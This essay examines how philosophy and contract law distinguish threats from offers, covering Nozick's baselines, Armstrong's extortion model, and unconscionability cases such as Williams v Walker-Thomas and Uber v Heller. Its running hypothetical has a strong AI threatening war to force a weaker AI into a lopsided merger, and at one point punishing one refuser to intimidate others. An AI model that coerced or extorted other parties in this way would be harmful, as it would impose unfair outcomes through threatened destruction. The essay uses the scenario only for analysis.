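A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her purse and leave her alone if she hands it over. A travel agent tells a customer that he will supply a holiday if she pays and not otherwise. Both proposals attach a consequence to each of two choices, so their form cannot separate the threat from the offer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Scott Anderson points out that "your money or your life" could be a robber's demand or a drug company's price for a life-saving medicine. To tell them apart, he compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, such as what normally happens. Being hurt for keeping her purse is worse than what normally happens to a passer-by, so the robber is making a threat. Customers normally get no holiday unless they pay, so the agent is making an offer.

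The philosopher Steiner put the comparison into symbols in 1975, and Stevens discusses his version in *Coercive Offers*. Let *a* be the value to the recipient of complying, *b* the value of refusing, and *n* the value of what would have happened without the proposal. Then

- an offer is a proposal for which *a* > *b* = *n*;
- a threat is one for which *n* > *a* > *b*;
- a "throffer", which combines a reward with a penalty, is one for which *a* > *n* > *b*.

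Stevens objects that some offers are so poor that refusing is better than accepting. The formula is still useful for proposals that the recipient has a reason to accept. In the worked example of a merger, the weak AI gets 0.10 if it complies and 0.07 if it refuses, because refusing means war. If peaceful coexistence would have continued without the proposal, *n*, the weak AI's payoff in the absence of a proposal, is 0.20 and the proposal is a threat. If the two would have fought anyway, *n* is 0.07 and the same proposal is an offer.

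Better terms alone would not turn the threat into an offer. Suppose the strong AI threatened war to obtain a merger that gave the weak AI 0.25. The weak AI would gain by complying, but refusing would leave it with 0.07 instead of 0.20. This is a throffer, which Anderson's method counts as a threat because refusing carries a penalty.

### The expected course of events

The modern debate began with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. He held, roughly, that one person coerces another by credibly proposing to make an action less attractive, if the other person avoids the action partly for that reason. His baseline for comparison was the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two differ in his best-known example.

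A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. If the baseline is what usually happens, his proposal is an offer, because refusing leaves the slave with the beating he would have suffered anyway. Nozick thought it was a threat, though. Using what usually happens as the baseline favours anyone who has mistreated the victim long enough to make the mistreatment normal. A strong AI could exploit this by starting a war and proposing a merger afterwards.

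Nozick's other example works the opposite way. A dealer regularly sells an addict a dose for $20. One day he refuses to sell unless the addict also beats somebody up. If the dealer ought not to sell drugs at all, his refusal leaves the addict no worse off than he should be, so the proposal would be an offer. Nozick considered it a threat because the addict could normally have bought the dose for money alone.

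Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a world in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the usual sale. This gives Nozick the answers he wants, but it is unclear why preferences should matter only when the baselines differ. Michael Gorr concluded that the recipient's preferences should always determine the baseline. Anderson replies that workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who says he will fire people for not working seems to be coercing them.

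It is also doubtful that a change for the worse is always a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick, compares the dealer with a shop that raises the price of bread after a year without changes. The shop is making a worse offer, and perhaps an unfair one, but it is not threatening its customers. *Times Travel* raises the same problem, because the cut in tickets left the agency much worse off than usual but no worse off than its contract allowed.

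### What the proposer ought to do

Using what morally ought to happen as the baseline solves the slave case. The owner ought not to beat the slave or own him, so a proposal to beat him unless he obeys is a threat.

The case of the drowning man is harder to classify. Someone in a boat could rescue him easily and safely but demands his life savings. Her demand is a threat if she has a duty to rescue him, because leaving him in the water would then make him worse off than he ought to be. Otherwise, it is a very valuable offer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Anderson accepts that if refusing an easy rescue violates nobody's rights, a rescuer can demand an exorbitant price without threatening or coercing anyone. Comparing her demand with what usually happens does not settle the question either, because the answer would then depend on how often people in boats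 rescue swimmers.

The moral baseline works best where people already agree. Almost everyone thinks beating people is wrong, but people disagree about duties to rescue, fair wages and the price of medicine, which are the cases where a test would be most useful. Two rival AIs may not agree on any rights at all.

### Subtracting the proposer

Harry Frankfurt suggested a baseline that seems to need no moral judgment. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on his theory from the same course, explains that he compared the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were last week, but no worse off than they would be without him. The slave owner's proposal is a threat by this test because without him nobody would beat the slave.

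By this comparison alone, the drowning man receives an offer, because without the boat he would drown. But Frankfurt thought that refusing to provide a benefit can be a threat if the proposer has the recipient "in his power". The recipient must need the benefit to avoid a serious loss of welfare and be unable to get it readily elsewhere, and the proposer must demand an unfair or improper price. Someone with magic boots that could carry him to safety at once would not be in a robber's power, because he would not depend on the robber for his life. The drowning man does depend on his rescuer for his life, and the price is his life savings, so on Frankfurt's account the rescuer is threatening him.

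Requiring an improper price makes the test depend on moral judgment again. Zimmerman (1981) challenges this requirement in *Coercive Wage Offers* with an example from Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give and the demand is just, so the price is not improper, but Zimmerman still regards the threat as coercive.

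It is also unclear whether the test should remove only the proposal or the proposer too. Without the owner's proposal, the slave would still receive his morning beating, so the test gives the right answer only if it removes the owner entirely. But removing a strong AI entirely might leave the weak one with the whole universe. Any merger the strong AI proposed would then count as a threat, however generous, because refusing it would leave the weak AI with far less than that.

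Frankfurt added that a threat coerces only if it creates a desire the victim cannot resist. Someone who calmly hands over a wallet because it is the sensible choice may be under duress, but on Frankfurt's theory he is not coerced. Few philosophers have followed him. His requirement resembles the theory of the overborne will that Atiyah attacked, and an AI that carefully compared its options before agreeing to merge would rarely meet it.

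### Coercive offers

Zimmerman asked whether an employer coerces a worker whose only alternative is starvation. Nozick had said that the worker chooses voluntarily as long as everyone else has acted within their rights. Zimmerman objected that this turns a question about freedom into one about justice, and that once people had settled who acted rightly, nobody would care whether to call the bargain coercive.

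Zimmerman therefore kept the expected course of events as his baseline and conceded that the slave owner makes an offer. But he argued that offers can coerce too. In his main example, two people own factories with terrible jobs on an island. One owner kidnaps a man from the mainland, where better jobs are available, and leaves him on the beach. The next day the kidnapper offers him a job, and his only alternative is to starve. In a second version, the other owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, finds him first and offers equally bad work. The man would rather work than starve, so both owners are making genuine offers, and both are exploiting him. Zimmerman holds that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper has prevented him from looking for work on the mainland.

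On Zimmerman's account, an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer to have started from a different, feasible position and the proposer is actively preventing the recipient from having it. The prevention can be indirect. Suppose a man secretly removes the life jacket from a boat, knowing that the passenger cannot swim. If the boat capsizes and he offers to rescue her in return for her life savings, he is coercing her, even though he did not throw her into the water. Zimmerman is also inclined to say that a seller who corners the market in penicillin coerces patients when he charges an outrageous price. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's supply, the seller would only be exploiting them.

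Zimmerman's distinction fits the trial court's decision in *Zuckerman*, since the buyers of Leffmann's Picasso were in the position of the second factory owner.

On Zimmerman's account, the strong AI in a merger cannot excuse its demand by pointing out that war has become normal. If the strong AI is keeping the war going, it is preventing a feasible peace in which the weak AI would get 0.20, so its offer of 0.10 is coercive, even though peace would give the strong AI 0.20 less than the merger. Zimmerman says that a proposer's losses can make an alternative unfeasible only when the proposer is merely failing to help. An owner who would lose money by freeing his slaves can still free them. The case is harder if each AI would attack only because it expected the other to, since each would then be preventing peace for the other.

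Anderson suggests that the disagreement about coercive offers may be mostly verbal. He would say that the kidnapping is coercive, not the job offer that follows. Two cases that an editor put to Zimmerman raise a deeper problem. In one, a thief takes a man's car and offers to return it if he performs an unpleasant task. In the other, the man had stolen the car himself, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. Zimmerman's conditions do not distinguish the cases, because both proposers remove the man from a position he preferred. Zimmerman admitted he was unsure about the second case and said we might have to give up some intuitions to keep the theory. That is a significant weakness, because the owner was only recovering his own property.

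Zimmerman also requires that complying be considerably better for the victim than refusing. In the merger example the difference is only 0.03 (0.10 − 0.07). A larger demand would shrink it further, so a proposal that took almost everything could fall below his threshold. Feinberg's measure of coercive pressure has the same weakness.

### Wertheimer's two-part test

In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer returned to a moral baseline. The proposer must threaten to make the victim worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights. Wertheimer added a second requirement, that the victim have no reasonable choice except to give in. He developed the test from American law on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches and medical treatment, so it closely resembles the test for duress, which requires illegitimate pressure and no reasonable alternative.

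Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* uses two examples to show the appeal of moral tests. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" seems coercive, but "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not, although the employee would lose the same job. Wertheimer's first requirement separates these proposals, as it separates Slander from Boycott. His second requirement also involves a moral judgment. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing would still be a reasonable choice if the demand were to commit murder.

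Critics say that moral definitions are circular, because people often call a proposal wrong on the grounds that it is coercive, and these definitions call it coercive on the grounds that it is wrong. Zimmerman made a related objection, that such definitions explain coercion in the wrong order. He thought that coercing someone is wrong because it frustrates their desire to avoid the choice they face, or because it treats their preferences as a mere means to the coercer's ends. Pointing to a duty that the slave owner had already broken leaves out both reasons. Moral definitions also have trouble with justified coercion. When a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot", the threat seems coercive even if the officer is entitled to make it.

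A defender can answer the charge of circularity by arguing that the threatened act is itself wrong. Shooting a passer-by is wrong whether or not anyone has demanded her purse, so the definition is not circular. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman accordingly defines wrongful coercion as threatening to do something immoral. This answer works for robbery but not for blackmail, where the threatened act may be permissible. The wrong must then lie in how the threat is connected to the demand, which is hard to describe without calling it improper pressure.

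Another reply is that the right definition of coercion depends on its purpose. Kiener reports that defenders of non-moral theories often admit that these do not directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. Berman therefore rejects a single concept of coercion. One sense may describe interference with someone's choices, another may explain why a victim is less to blame, and a third may explain why consent does not count. The police officer's threat is coercive in the first sense, but that alone does not make it wrong. This is a good reason to prefer Wertheimer's test when deciding whether a contract binds, although we still need a separate account of the rights on which the test depends.

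### Power to withhold and power to enforce

A moral or legal baseline usually treats the parties' property as settled before they start to bargain. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that property itself rests on coercion. He traced bargaining power to the power to withhold things, which the law backs with force. A shopkeeper can charge a hungry customer for bread because the state will stop the customer from taking it. Employers can also withhold wages, and workers can withhold their labour.

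In a passage that Quotewise's *Robert Lee Hale* reproduces, Hale argued that the law forbids a non-owner to handle someone's property even peacefully, so the hungry customer can break the law without hitting anyone. He was replying to a writer called Carver, who thought the government only prevented non-owners from using force against owners.

Nozick's view of the starving worker depends on everyone else acting within their rights, and Hale points out that those rights are backed by force. If the law gave the worker a right to food, the same employer would have to offer better terms. But if all bargaining power rests on coercion, a court cannot use the presence of coercion to decide which bargains to cancel. Hale shows that the legal baseline is a choice, but choosing one baseline over another requires a separate justification.

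Joan McGregor tried to distinguish threats from offers by the power one party has over the other. She thought a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, it can influence whether some serious harm occurs, and it takes advantage of its position. On her view, the drowning man's rescuer coerces him even though the rescuer did not put him in the water. She therefore rejected the distinction between coercion and exploitation that Zimmerman relies on.

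Anderson's theory drops the baseline altogether. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he separates theories that explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes from theories that focus on the coercer. He notes that philosophers since Nozick have mostly studied the victim and have left out direct physical force, such as confinement by prison walls, because it involves no proposal and does not work through the victim's choices. Anderson thinks this omission is a mistake, because jailers use walls and threats of punishment together.

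He defines coercion as using power to enforce decisions about what another person will or will not do. People usually have this power because they can use force or violence to constrain, disable or harm others. A coercer may acquire the power, for instance by taking up arms, or already have it, as a police officer does. On this account, criminal law is coercive even towards people who never planned to commit a crime, because coercion does not have to change anyone's choice of a particular action.

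Anderson's theory describes a power-weighted merger well. A strong AI that builds an arsenal and then uses it to make a weaker one agree is coercing it, whether or not the weaker one had expected war. Murphy had no comparable power when he refused to sell his shares without an extra payment, because he could not force the other owners to do anything. But Anderson's theory covers courts and police officers as well as robbers, so to decide whether a coerced agreement should bind, we still have to ask whether the coercer was entitled to use its power.

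### Armstrong's model of extortion

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has modelled extortion as a short game, which makes explicit that extortion depends on a baseline. The extorter either does nothing, and the default outcome follows, or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists. If the victim resists, the extorter decides whether to carry out the threat.

Armstrong lists several conditions for extortion. The victim's surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter, or there would be no point in threatening. Surrender must leave the victim worse off than the default, or the threat isn't a true one. Carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than either the default or backing down. It must also leave the victim worse off than the default, which distinguishes extortion from ordinary bargaining, in which each side threatens only to walk away.

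The conditions can be checked against the worked example, assuming that backing down would leave the two AIs at peace.

| Condition | If the default is peace | If the default is war |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender is best for the strong AI | Yes: 0.90, against 0.70 in peace and 0.63 in war | Yes: 0.90, against 0.63 in war |
| Surrender is worse than the default for the weak AI | Yes: 0.10 against 0.20 | No: 0.10 against 0.07 |
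| Carrying out the threat is worse for the strong AI than the default or backing down | Yes: 0.63 against 0.70 | No: it is the default |
| Carrying out the threat is worse than the default for the weak AI | Yes: 0.07 against 0.20 | No: it is the default |

The proposal meets every condition for extortion when compared with peace, but it is an offer that gives the weak AI an extra 0.03 when compared with war.

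Real negotiators disagree about the default and try to change it. In the Cuban missile crisis, one of Armstrong's examples, the Americans saw the default as a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union thought any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, nuclear war began to look like the default, and compared with nuclear war almost no demand is extortion. A negotiator can also make the default look worse by claiming that he may be unable to control his army.

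Armstrong stresses that his model does not measure fairness. A boycott can force a company to treat people fairly and still count as extortion, depending on the default. A proposal can also count as an offer even when the party making it behaves much worse. Suppose war between the two AIs would destroy only 0.10 of the total instead of 0.30. The strong AI could then expect 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 from fighting, more than the 0.70 it gets in peace. It would attack without a deal, so war is the default. The merger gives the weak AI 0.10, more than the 0.09 it could expect from war, so the merger counts as an offer.

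With these odds, the strong AI prefers war to peace if war would destroy less than about 0.22 of the total, which changes the result. The less it would destroy by conquering its rival, the less its demand resembles extortion. Elhauge's idea of a contrived threat has the same consequence, and so does Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings. Nozick discussed an employer who tells workers it will close the business if they vote for a union. He thought the employer may be warning them if it would prefer to close in that event. That seems reasonable for an unprofitable business, but it is a poor defence of an AI that would start a war because it expects to profit.

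### Would the target gain by being known to refuse?

Under a rival test, a proposal is extortion if the target would be better off with a reputation for never giving in, and trade if she would be better off with a reputation for being willing to deal. A robber has no reason to threaten someone who he knows will never hand over her purse. A shop also ignores people who never buy anything, but they lose the chance to buy things they want.

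Suppose the strong AI knows that the weak one will reject any power-weighted merger. In the original example, the strong AI then chooses peace, which gives it 0.70, over war, which gives it 0.63. The weak AI keeps 0.20, more than the 0.10 it would get from the merger, so the proposal is extortion. If war destroys only 0.10, the strong AI attacks anyway, and the weak one can expect 0.09, less than the merger's 0.10, so the proposal is trade. Armstrong's model gives the same answers, but the new test derives them from the strong AI's incentives, so the parties don't have to agree on a default.

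Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on exactly what the target refuses. If a drowning man will never pay for a rescue, and his rescuer will not act for free, he drowns, so her proposal is a trade. If he will pay a modest fee but never his life savings, she has a reason to lower her price, so the same proposal is extortion. Most hard bargaining resembles the second case, because any buyer would gain if sellers knew that she would never pay more than a low price.

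The test has a more serious problem when other potential victims are watching. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter has a reason to punish it, because this will frighten the other nineteen. He might even want one target to resist. A shopkeeper known for never paying protection money may therefore have his shop burned down as an example, when paying would have saved it. Since his reputation for refusing makes him worse off, the test classifies the demand as trade, though a protection racket is one of the clearest cases of extortion.

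The same could happen if a strong AI faced twenty weak ones in separate disputes, each with the figures in the worked example. Fighting one that refused to merge would leave the strong AI 0.07 worse off than peace, while each additional AI it frightened into merging would leave it 0.20 better off. It would therefore benefit from fighting the first one that refused, even if this persuaded only one of the others to merge.

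One could repair the test by asking whether the targets would gain if they were all known to refuse. The twenty shopkeepers would, because punishing one of them would no longer frighten the others into paying. But a monopolist's customers would also gain if they were all known to reject its prices, so the repaired test would treat ordinary monopoly pricing as extortion. Commenters on the post have a similar dispute about a dominant buyer, such as Walmart, that deals only with suppliers who charge very low prices. One calls this extortion because a small supplier has to sell to the dominant buyer to survive. Another disagrees because turning a supplier away does Walmart no harm as long as it can find an adequate one that will meet its demands. The reply is that Walmart bears the cost of checking and hiring another supplier, and accepts it to build a reputation.

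If there are only two powers, neither has third parties to impress. Armstrong gives the Cold War as an example and says that extortion and hard bargaining are then essentially the same, because the rivals have no clear default and neither can leave the contest. Both can also try to become known for refusing. If the weak AI has committed to rejecting anything below 0.20 and the strong AI has committed to attacking unless it gets 0.90, they will go to war. The expected results are 0.63 for the strong AI and 0.07 for the weak one, though both would have done better in peace.

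## Unconscionability in contract law

A court can find a contract unconscionable even if nobody made a threat. Suppose a lender charges a desperate borrower ten times the usual rate of interest. On most theories of coercion, this is an offer rather than a threat. A court may still decline to enforce the loan because of unfairness in how the borrower came to agree (procedural unfairness) and in the terms themselves (substantive unfairness).

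Courts usually require both weakness in one party's bargaining position and terms that are unfair to that party. A claim of unconscionability would therefore usually fail if it came from an experienced investor who paid far too much for a company, or from a buyer with little education who paid the market price for a house. When a weak party agrees to terrible terms, she probably misunderstood them or was in no position to refuse them, rather than intending to make a gift or take a gamble. Courts in different countries disagree about how serious her weakness must be and whether the stronger party must know of it.

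### The American rule

Courts of equity have long refused to help enforce very harsh bargains. In *Campbell Soup v Wentz* (1948), farmers had agreed to sell Campbell their carrots for at most $30 a ton. When the market price rose to $90, they sold some of the carrots to someone else, and Campbell asked the court to make them deliver the rest. The judges refused because of a clause that let Campbell reject carrots in some circumstances and still forbid the farmers to sell them elsewhere. They did not object to the price, and Campbell could still have sued for damages.

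Courts hearing ordinary claims for damages did not openly use such a power. *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a history of the doctrine in California, describes how judges reached fair results by bending other rules, such as those on interpretation. In one Utah case, judges decided that a ketchup contract's time limit for complaints did not cover defects visible only under a microscope.

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted. Section 2-302, which the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-302* (1963) sets out in full, gives judges an open-ended power to refuse to enforce a contract for the sale of goods, or a clause in one, that was unconscionable when the parties made it. The parties must have a chance to present evidence of the contract's or clause's commercial setting, purpose and effect. Section 208 of the Restatement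 (Second) of Contracts extends almost the same rule to contracts of every kind.

Neither section defines "unconscionable". The drafters' official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) prints with its version of the Code, offers a "basic test" of whether the clauses are "so one-sided as to be unconscionable" in their commercial context, but this test is circular. The comment is more helpful about the section's purpose, which is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to undo a division of risks merely because one side had more bargaining power.

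In 1967 the American legal scholar Arthur Leff argued that section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code was empty because it let judges condemn a contract as "unconscionable" without explaining what was wrong with it. He distinguished defects in the bargaining process, which he called procedural unconscionability, from defects in the resulting terms, which he called substantive unconscionability. The section's official comment did not make this distinction clearly, and the ten cases it cites are little help, because in most of them judges read a disclaimer or a time limit narrowly. Defenders of the section replied that negligence law also rests on an open standard, "reasonable care", which judges have made more definite one case at a time. The reply is fair, but it depends on judges giving reasons that later judges can use. American courts adopted Leff's distinction partly to help them give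 such reasons.

### *Williams v Walker-Thomas*

The best-known American decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965). Walker-Thomas sold household goods in Washington on instalments. Its printed form described each sale as a lease, so the customer became the owner only after paying the full price, and the store could take the goods back if she missed a payment. An obscure clause divided every payment among all her purchases in proportion to what she still owed on each, so no balance reached zero until she had paid for everything.

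In April 1962 Ora Lee Williams owed the store $164 from earlier purchases when it sold her a stereo for $514.95. If she had paid $68, about $16 would have gone towards the old purchases and $52 towards the stereo. The store knew that she was supporting seven children on $218 a month from the government, because the amount appeared on the back of the contract. She soon missed a payment. Farr (2023) recounts in *The Other Walker Thomas* that, after she had paid on time for nearly five years, a US marshal seized everything she had bought from the store.

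A local appeal court condemned the store's conduct but thought only Congress could provide a remedy. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. Judge Skelly Wright held that a contract is unconscionable when one party had no "meaningful choice" and the terms unreasonably favour the other. Gross inequality of bargaining power can remove meaningful choice. A judge should also consider whether the weaker party, given her education, had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms, or whether the seller had buried them in fine print. People who sign without reading normally bear the risk of bad terms. Wright thought this rule should not apply when someone with little bargaining power signs a commercially unreasonable contract and knows little or nothing of its terms.

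The court did not decide whether Williams's contracts were unconscionable. It sent the case back to the trial judge because he had made no findings on the point. Judge Danaher dissented. He thought Williams had probably understood her position, and he preferred to leave the regulation of credit sales to Congress.

Leff's criticism applies to Wright's opinion too. The unfairness could lie in the clause that spread the payments, in the price, or in selling an expensive stereo to someone so poor. A court that objected to the clause could strike it out and leave the sale alone. But if it objected to selling luxuries to poor people on credit, stores could comply only by turning them away.

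### The sliding scale

Some American courts set a separate minimum for each kind of unfairness. A growing majority use a sliding scale, on which more of one kind makes up for less of the other. The idea comes from the legal scholar John Spanogle, who noticed that equity courts around 1900 had paid less attention to the bargaining process when the terms were harsher.

California's courts use the sliding scale more than any others. In *Carboni v Arrospide* (1991), a desperate borrower who could not find another lender had agreed to pay 200% interest a year on a loan of $99,000, about ten times the standard rate. The court said the terms were so harsh that the contract was unconscionable even if the procedural unfairness was slight.

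In *OTO v Kho* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement between a car dealership and a mechanic, more because of how the dealership had obtained his signature than because of the terms. The dealership had sent an employee to his workstation with a stack of papers, which the mechanic signed within a few minutes while the employee waited. Among them was a densely printed agreement to have disputes decided by a private arbitrator instead of a court. The court assumed that similar terms might have been acceptable in other circumstances.

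*Sliding Scales of Justice* approves of *Kho* and argues that courts should sometimes act on extreme unfairness in either the terms or the bargaining alone. The argument is more convincing for terms. Wright had already observed that a one-sided bargain is evidence of unequal bargaining power, so very harsh terms may reveal a weakness that is hard to prove directly. If the terms are fair, however, the weaker party has usually lost little, and fraud and duress already cover the worst ways of obtaining a signature.

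### England and Australia

English law has no general doctrine against bargains between unequal parties. Lord Denning tried to create one in *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974). Herbert Bundy, an elderly farmer, had mortgaged his farmhouse, his only asset, to guarantee the debts of his son's failing company. A bank official had brought the forms to the farm already filled in, and Bundy, who trusted the bank, signed them without independent advice. The Court of Appeal cancelled the guarantee and the mortgage. The other two judges relied on undue influence, because the bank had let Bundy depend on its advice while acting in its own interest.

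Lord Denning went further, concluding that the existing cases on duress, undue influence, harsh bargains and rescue at sea all rested on "inequality of bargaining power". Under his principle, a court should help someone who, without independent advice, agreed to very unfair terms because need, desire, ignorance or infirmity had seriously impaired their bargaining power. Despite the principle's name, inequality alone would not satisfy it. There also had to be undue pressure or influence by the other party or for its benefit, though that party did not need to have acted wrongly.

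In *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985), the House of Lords disapproved of a general principle against inequality of bargaining power. Mrs Morgan and her husband were about to lose their home to another lender, and the bank lent them the money to keep it in return for a mortgage. She later claimed undue influence. The House upheld the mortgage, which secured an ordinary loan on ordinary terms. Lord Scarman doubted that the law needed a general principle, because Parliament had passed statutes to protect consumers and borrowers and could decide what further protection they needed.

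English courts still apply an older and narrower doctrine of unconscionable bargains. The claimant must have been at a serious disadvantage, the terms must be oppressive, and the stronger party must have taken advantage in a morally reprehensible way. Lord Hodge used this tradition to define illegitimate threats in *Times Travel*.

Australian law gives more protection. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly Italian couple with limited English mortgaged land to guarantee the debts of their son's building company. They thought their liability was limited to $50,000 and six months, but it was unlimited in both amount and duration. The bank knew the company was in serious trouble and had helped it appear healthy. Its manager got the couple's signatures at their home without making sure they understood the document.

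The High Court set the mortgage aside. Justice Mason said that a claimant needs a "special disadvantage" that seriously affects their ability to judge their own best interests. A difference in bargaining power alone is not enough. The stronger party must also have known of the disadvantage, or of facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect it. If the claimant proves both, the stronger party has to show that the transaction was fair.

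The court later interpreted the knowledge requirement more strictly. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a gambler who had lost more than $20 million at a casino claimed that it had exploited his addiction. The court rejected his claim, holding that a casino dealing with a customer in the ordinary course of business must actually have known of his disadvantage or deliberately ignored it. A claim cannot succeed merely because a more careful business would have discovered the disadvantage.

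### *Uber v Heller*

To find a contract unconscionable, Canadian courts require an inequality of bargaining power and an "improvident" bargain, one that unduly harms the weaker party or unduly benefits the stronger. The leading authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. In 2017 he started a class action against Uber, claiming that its drivers were employees entitled to the protection of Ontario's employment law.

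Uber asked the court to halt the case because Heller had accepted a fourteen-page contract by clicking "I agree" twice. The contract required drivers to take every dispute to mediation and then to arbitration, under Dutch law and the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, with Amsterdam as the place of arbitration. Starting this process would have cost Heller 14,500 US dollars in fees, or about 19,000 Canadian dollars, before he paid a lawyer. These fees were not mentioned in the contract. Heller earned between 400 and 600 Canadian dollars a week, so the fees would have taken between 61% and 91% of his yearly earnings before tax. By his account, a typical driver's claim was for less than $100.

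Seven of the nine judges held that the clause was unconscionable. In their joint opinion, Justices Abella and Rowe said that bargaining power is unequal when one party cannot adequately protect its interests in making the contract. They said this commonly happens when the weaker party depends so heavily on the stronger that it would accept almost any terms, or when only the stronger party can fully understand what the terms mean.

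A judge should assess the bargain differently in the two examples. Almost any agreement is an improvement for someone in desperate circumstances, so the judge should ask whether the stronger party has gained too much, for instance by charging far more than the market price. If the weaker party did not understand the terms, the judge should ask whether the terms defeat its reasonable expectations. In the worked example of a merger, a strong AI could not pass the first test merely by showing that the weak AI gets 0.10 instead of the 0.07 it could expect from war. The judge would also consider that the strong AI takes 0.27 of the 0.30 that the two save by not fighting.

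Judges must assess the bargain as it stood when the parties made it, so the doctrine does not help someone whose fair contract later becomes a burden because circumstances change. Uber asked the court to adopt a stricter test that some Canadian courts already used. That test required a "grossly" unfair deal, an "overwhelming" imbalance of power, no independent advice, and a stronger party that knowingly took advantage. The majority rejected it. In the majority's view, advice matters only as far as it helps the weaker party, and it may not help someone who understands the terms but is too desperate to refuse them. The majority also did not require proof that the stronger party knew of the other's weakness, because accidental exploitation harms the victim just as much.

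Heller could not negotiate the contract, and nothing in it would have alerted him to the fees. The fees were out of proportion to any claim he was likely to have. Because he could enforce his other rights only by paying the fees, the majority called those rights "illusory".

Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid but would have relied on public policy. Courts had refused for centuries to enforce terms that prevent a party from getting any legal decision on its rights, and he thought this clause was in effect an agreement not to arbitrate. He argued that unconscionability requires a particular vulnerability, such as illness or extreme need, and that the stronger party must at least have had reason to know of it. In his view, Heller's only disadvantage was that he could not negotiate a standard contract, and millions of people accept such contracts. Brown also noted that, on the majority's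 reasoning, Uber might have saved the clause by stating the fee in it, although drivers would have been no more able to pay.

Justice Côté dissented and would have sent the dispute to arbitration on condition that Uber advanced the fees. She noted that Heller could have taken as long as he liked to read the contract, and that he had been capable of making more than 300 complaints through Uber's internal procedure. She pointed out that the amount of his claim was unknown, that the court had no evidence of his finances when he signed, and that Uber had agreed to hold the hearing in Ontario. She also thought the fees were fair because they applied to both sides and made small claims just as uneconomic for Uber. This last argument is weak, because a company that collects the money and pays its drivers rarely needs to bring small claims against them.

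### Is the Canadian test too open?

Girgis, in *The Expansion of Unconscionability*, argues that most standard contracts could fail the majority's test because they contain difficult language that the customer cannot negotiate. Judges would then have to decide, with little guidance, which contracts are fair. She thinks legislatures should do this instead, since they can write detailed rules that let companies plan ahead. She is not sure that Heller's bargain was improvident, since Uber's free internal procedure had settled most of his complaints within 48 hours. Like Brown, she would have struck the clause down on public policy grounds.

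The majority in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* cited American law to show that linking standard form contracts with unconscionability was not new. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case argues that few American courts would find procedural unfairness only because a contract was a standard form. Many also look for another factor, such as a monopoly, a hidden term or too little time to read. The comment adds that the fees missing from the contract would have given the majority a narrower reason to find for Heller. The majority also did not need to relax the test, because Ontario's Court of Appeal had already found the clause unconscionable under the stricter one.

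The majority kept freedom of contract as the general rule and allowed judges to intervene only where the usual reason for enforcing a bargain, that each party can look after itself, does not hold. A standard contract does not by itself prove inequality, because the customer may be an experienced business or the company may have explained the terms clearly. The majority also expected the doctrine to encourage companies to write clearer, less one-sided contracts. They accepted that fairness depends on context and that no formula can capture it.

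This establishes when judges should examine the terms but not how bad the terms must be. The stricter test has the same problem, because "grossly" is no more exact than "unduly". Requiring knowledge, however, would make contracts more certain. Without that requirement, as Brown complained, a company cannot tell when it signs a contract whether some unknown weakness will later let the other side escape. But a company that deals with millions of people through an app knows almost nothing about any of them. The majority therefore had good reason to fear that a strict requirement of knowledge would put standard contracts beyond challenge.

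| | Weakness | Terms | Must the stronger party know of the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, most states | No meaningful choice | Unreasonably one-sided | No, but knowledge is relevant |
| England | Serious disadvantage | Oppressive | Yes, and it must have acted reprehensibly |
| Australia | Special disadvantage | The stronger party must show that the deal was fair | Yes |
| Canada | Inability to protect one's interests | Improvident | No |

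### Which weaknesses count

All four legal systems protect people who cannot understand what they are signing, at least in extreme cases. The cause may be personal, such as illness or poor English, or it may be the document itself. Good independent advice usually removes this inability.

Dependence is different because the weaker party may be able to understand the terms. Bundy could have read the guarantee, but he relied on the bank to tell him whether to sign it. Courts are suspicious when someone invites another person's trust and then makes a profitable deal with them.

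Necessity is the hardest weakness to distinguish from an ordinary lack of bargaining power. In the Australian case *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a wealthy property developer told his fiancée, who had moved from abroad to marry him, that there would be no wedding unless she signed a prenuptial agreement. She had almost no money, the wedding was only days away, and her family had already arrived for it. Her lawyer explained that the terms were terrible and told her not to sign, but she did. The High Court set the agreement aside, even though she had understood it and received good advice, because her fiancé knew that she had no real choice and had helped to create the urgency.

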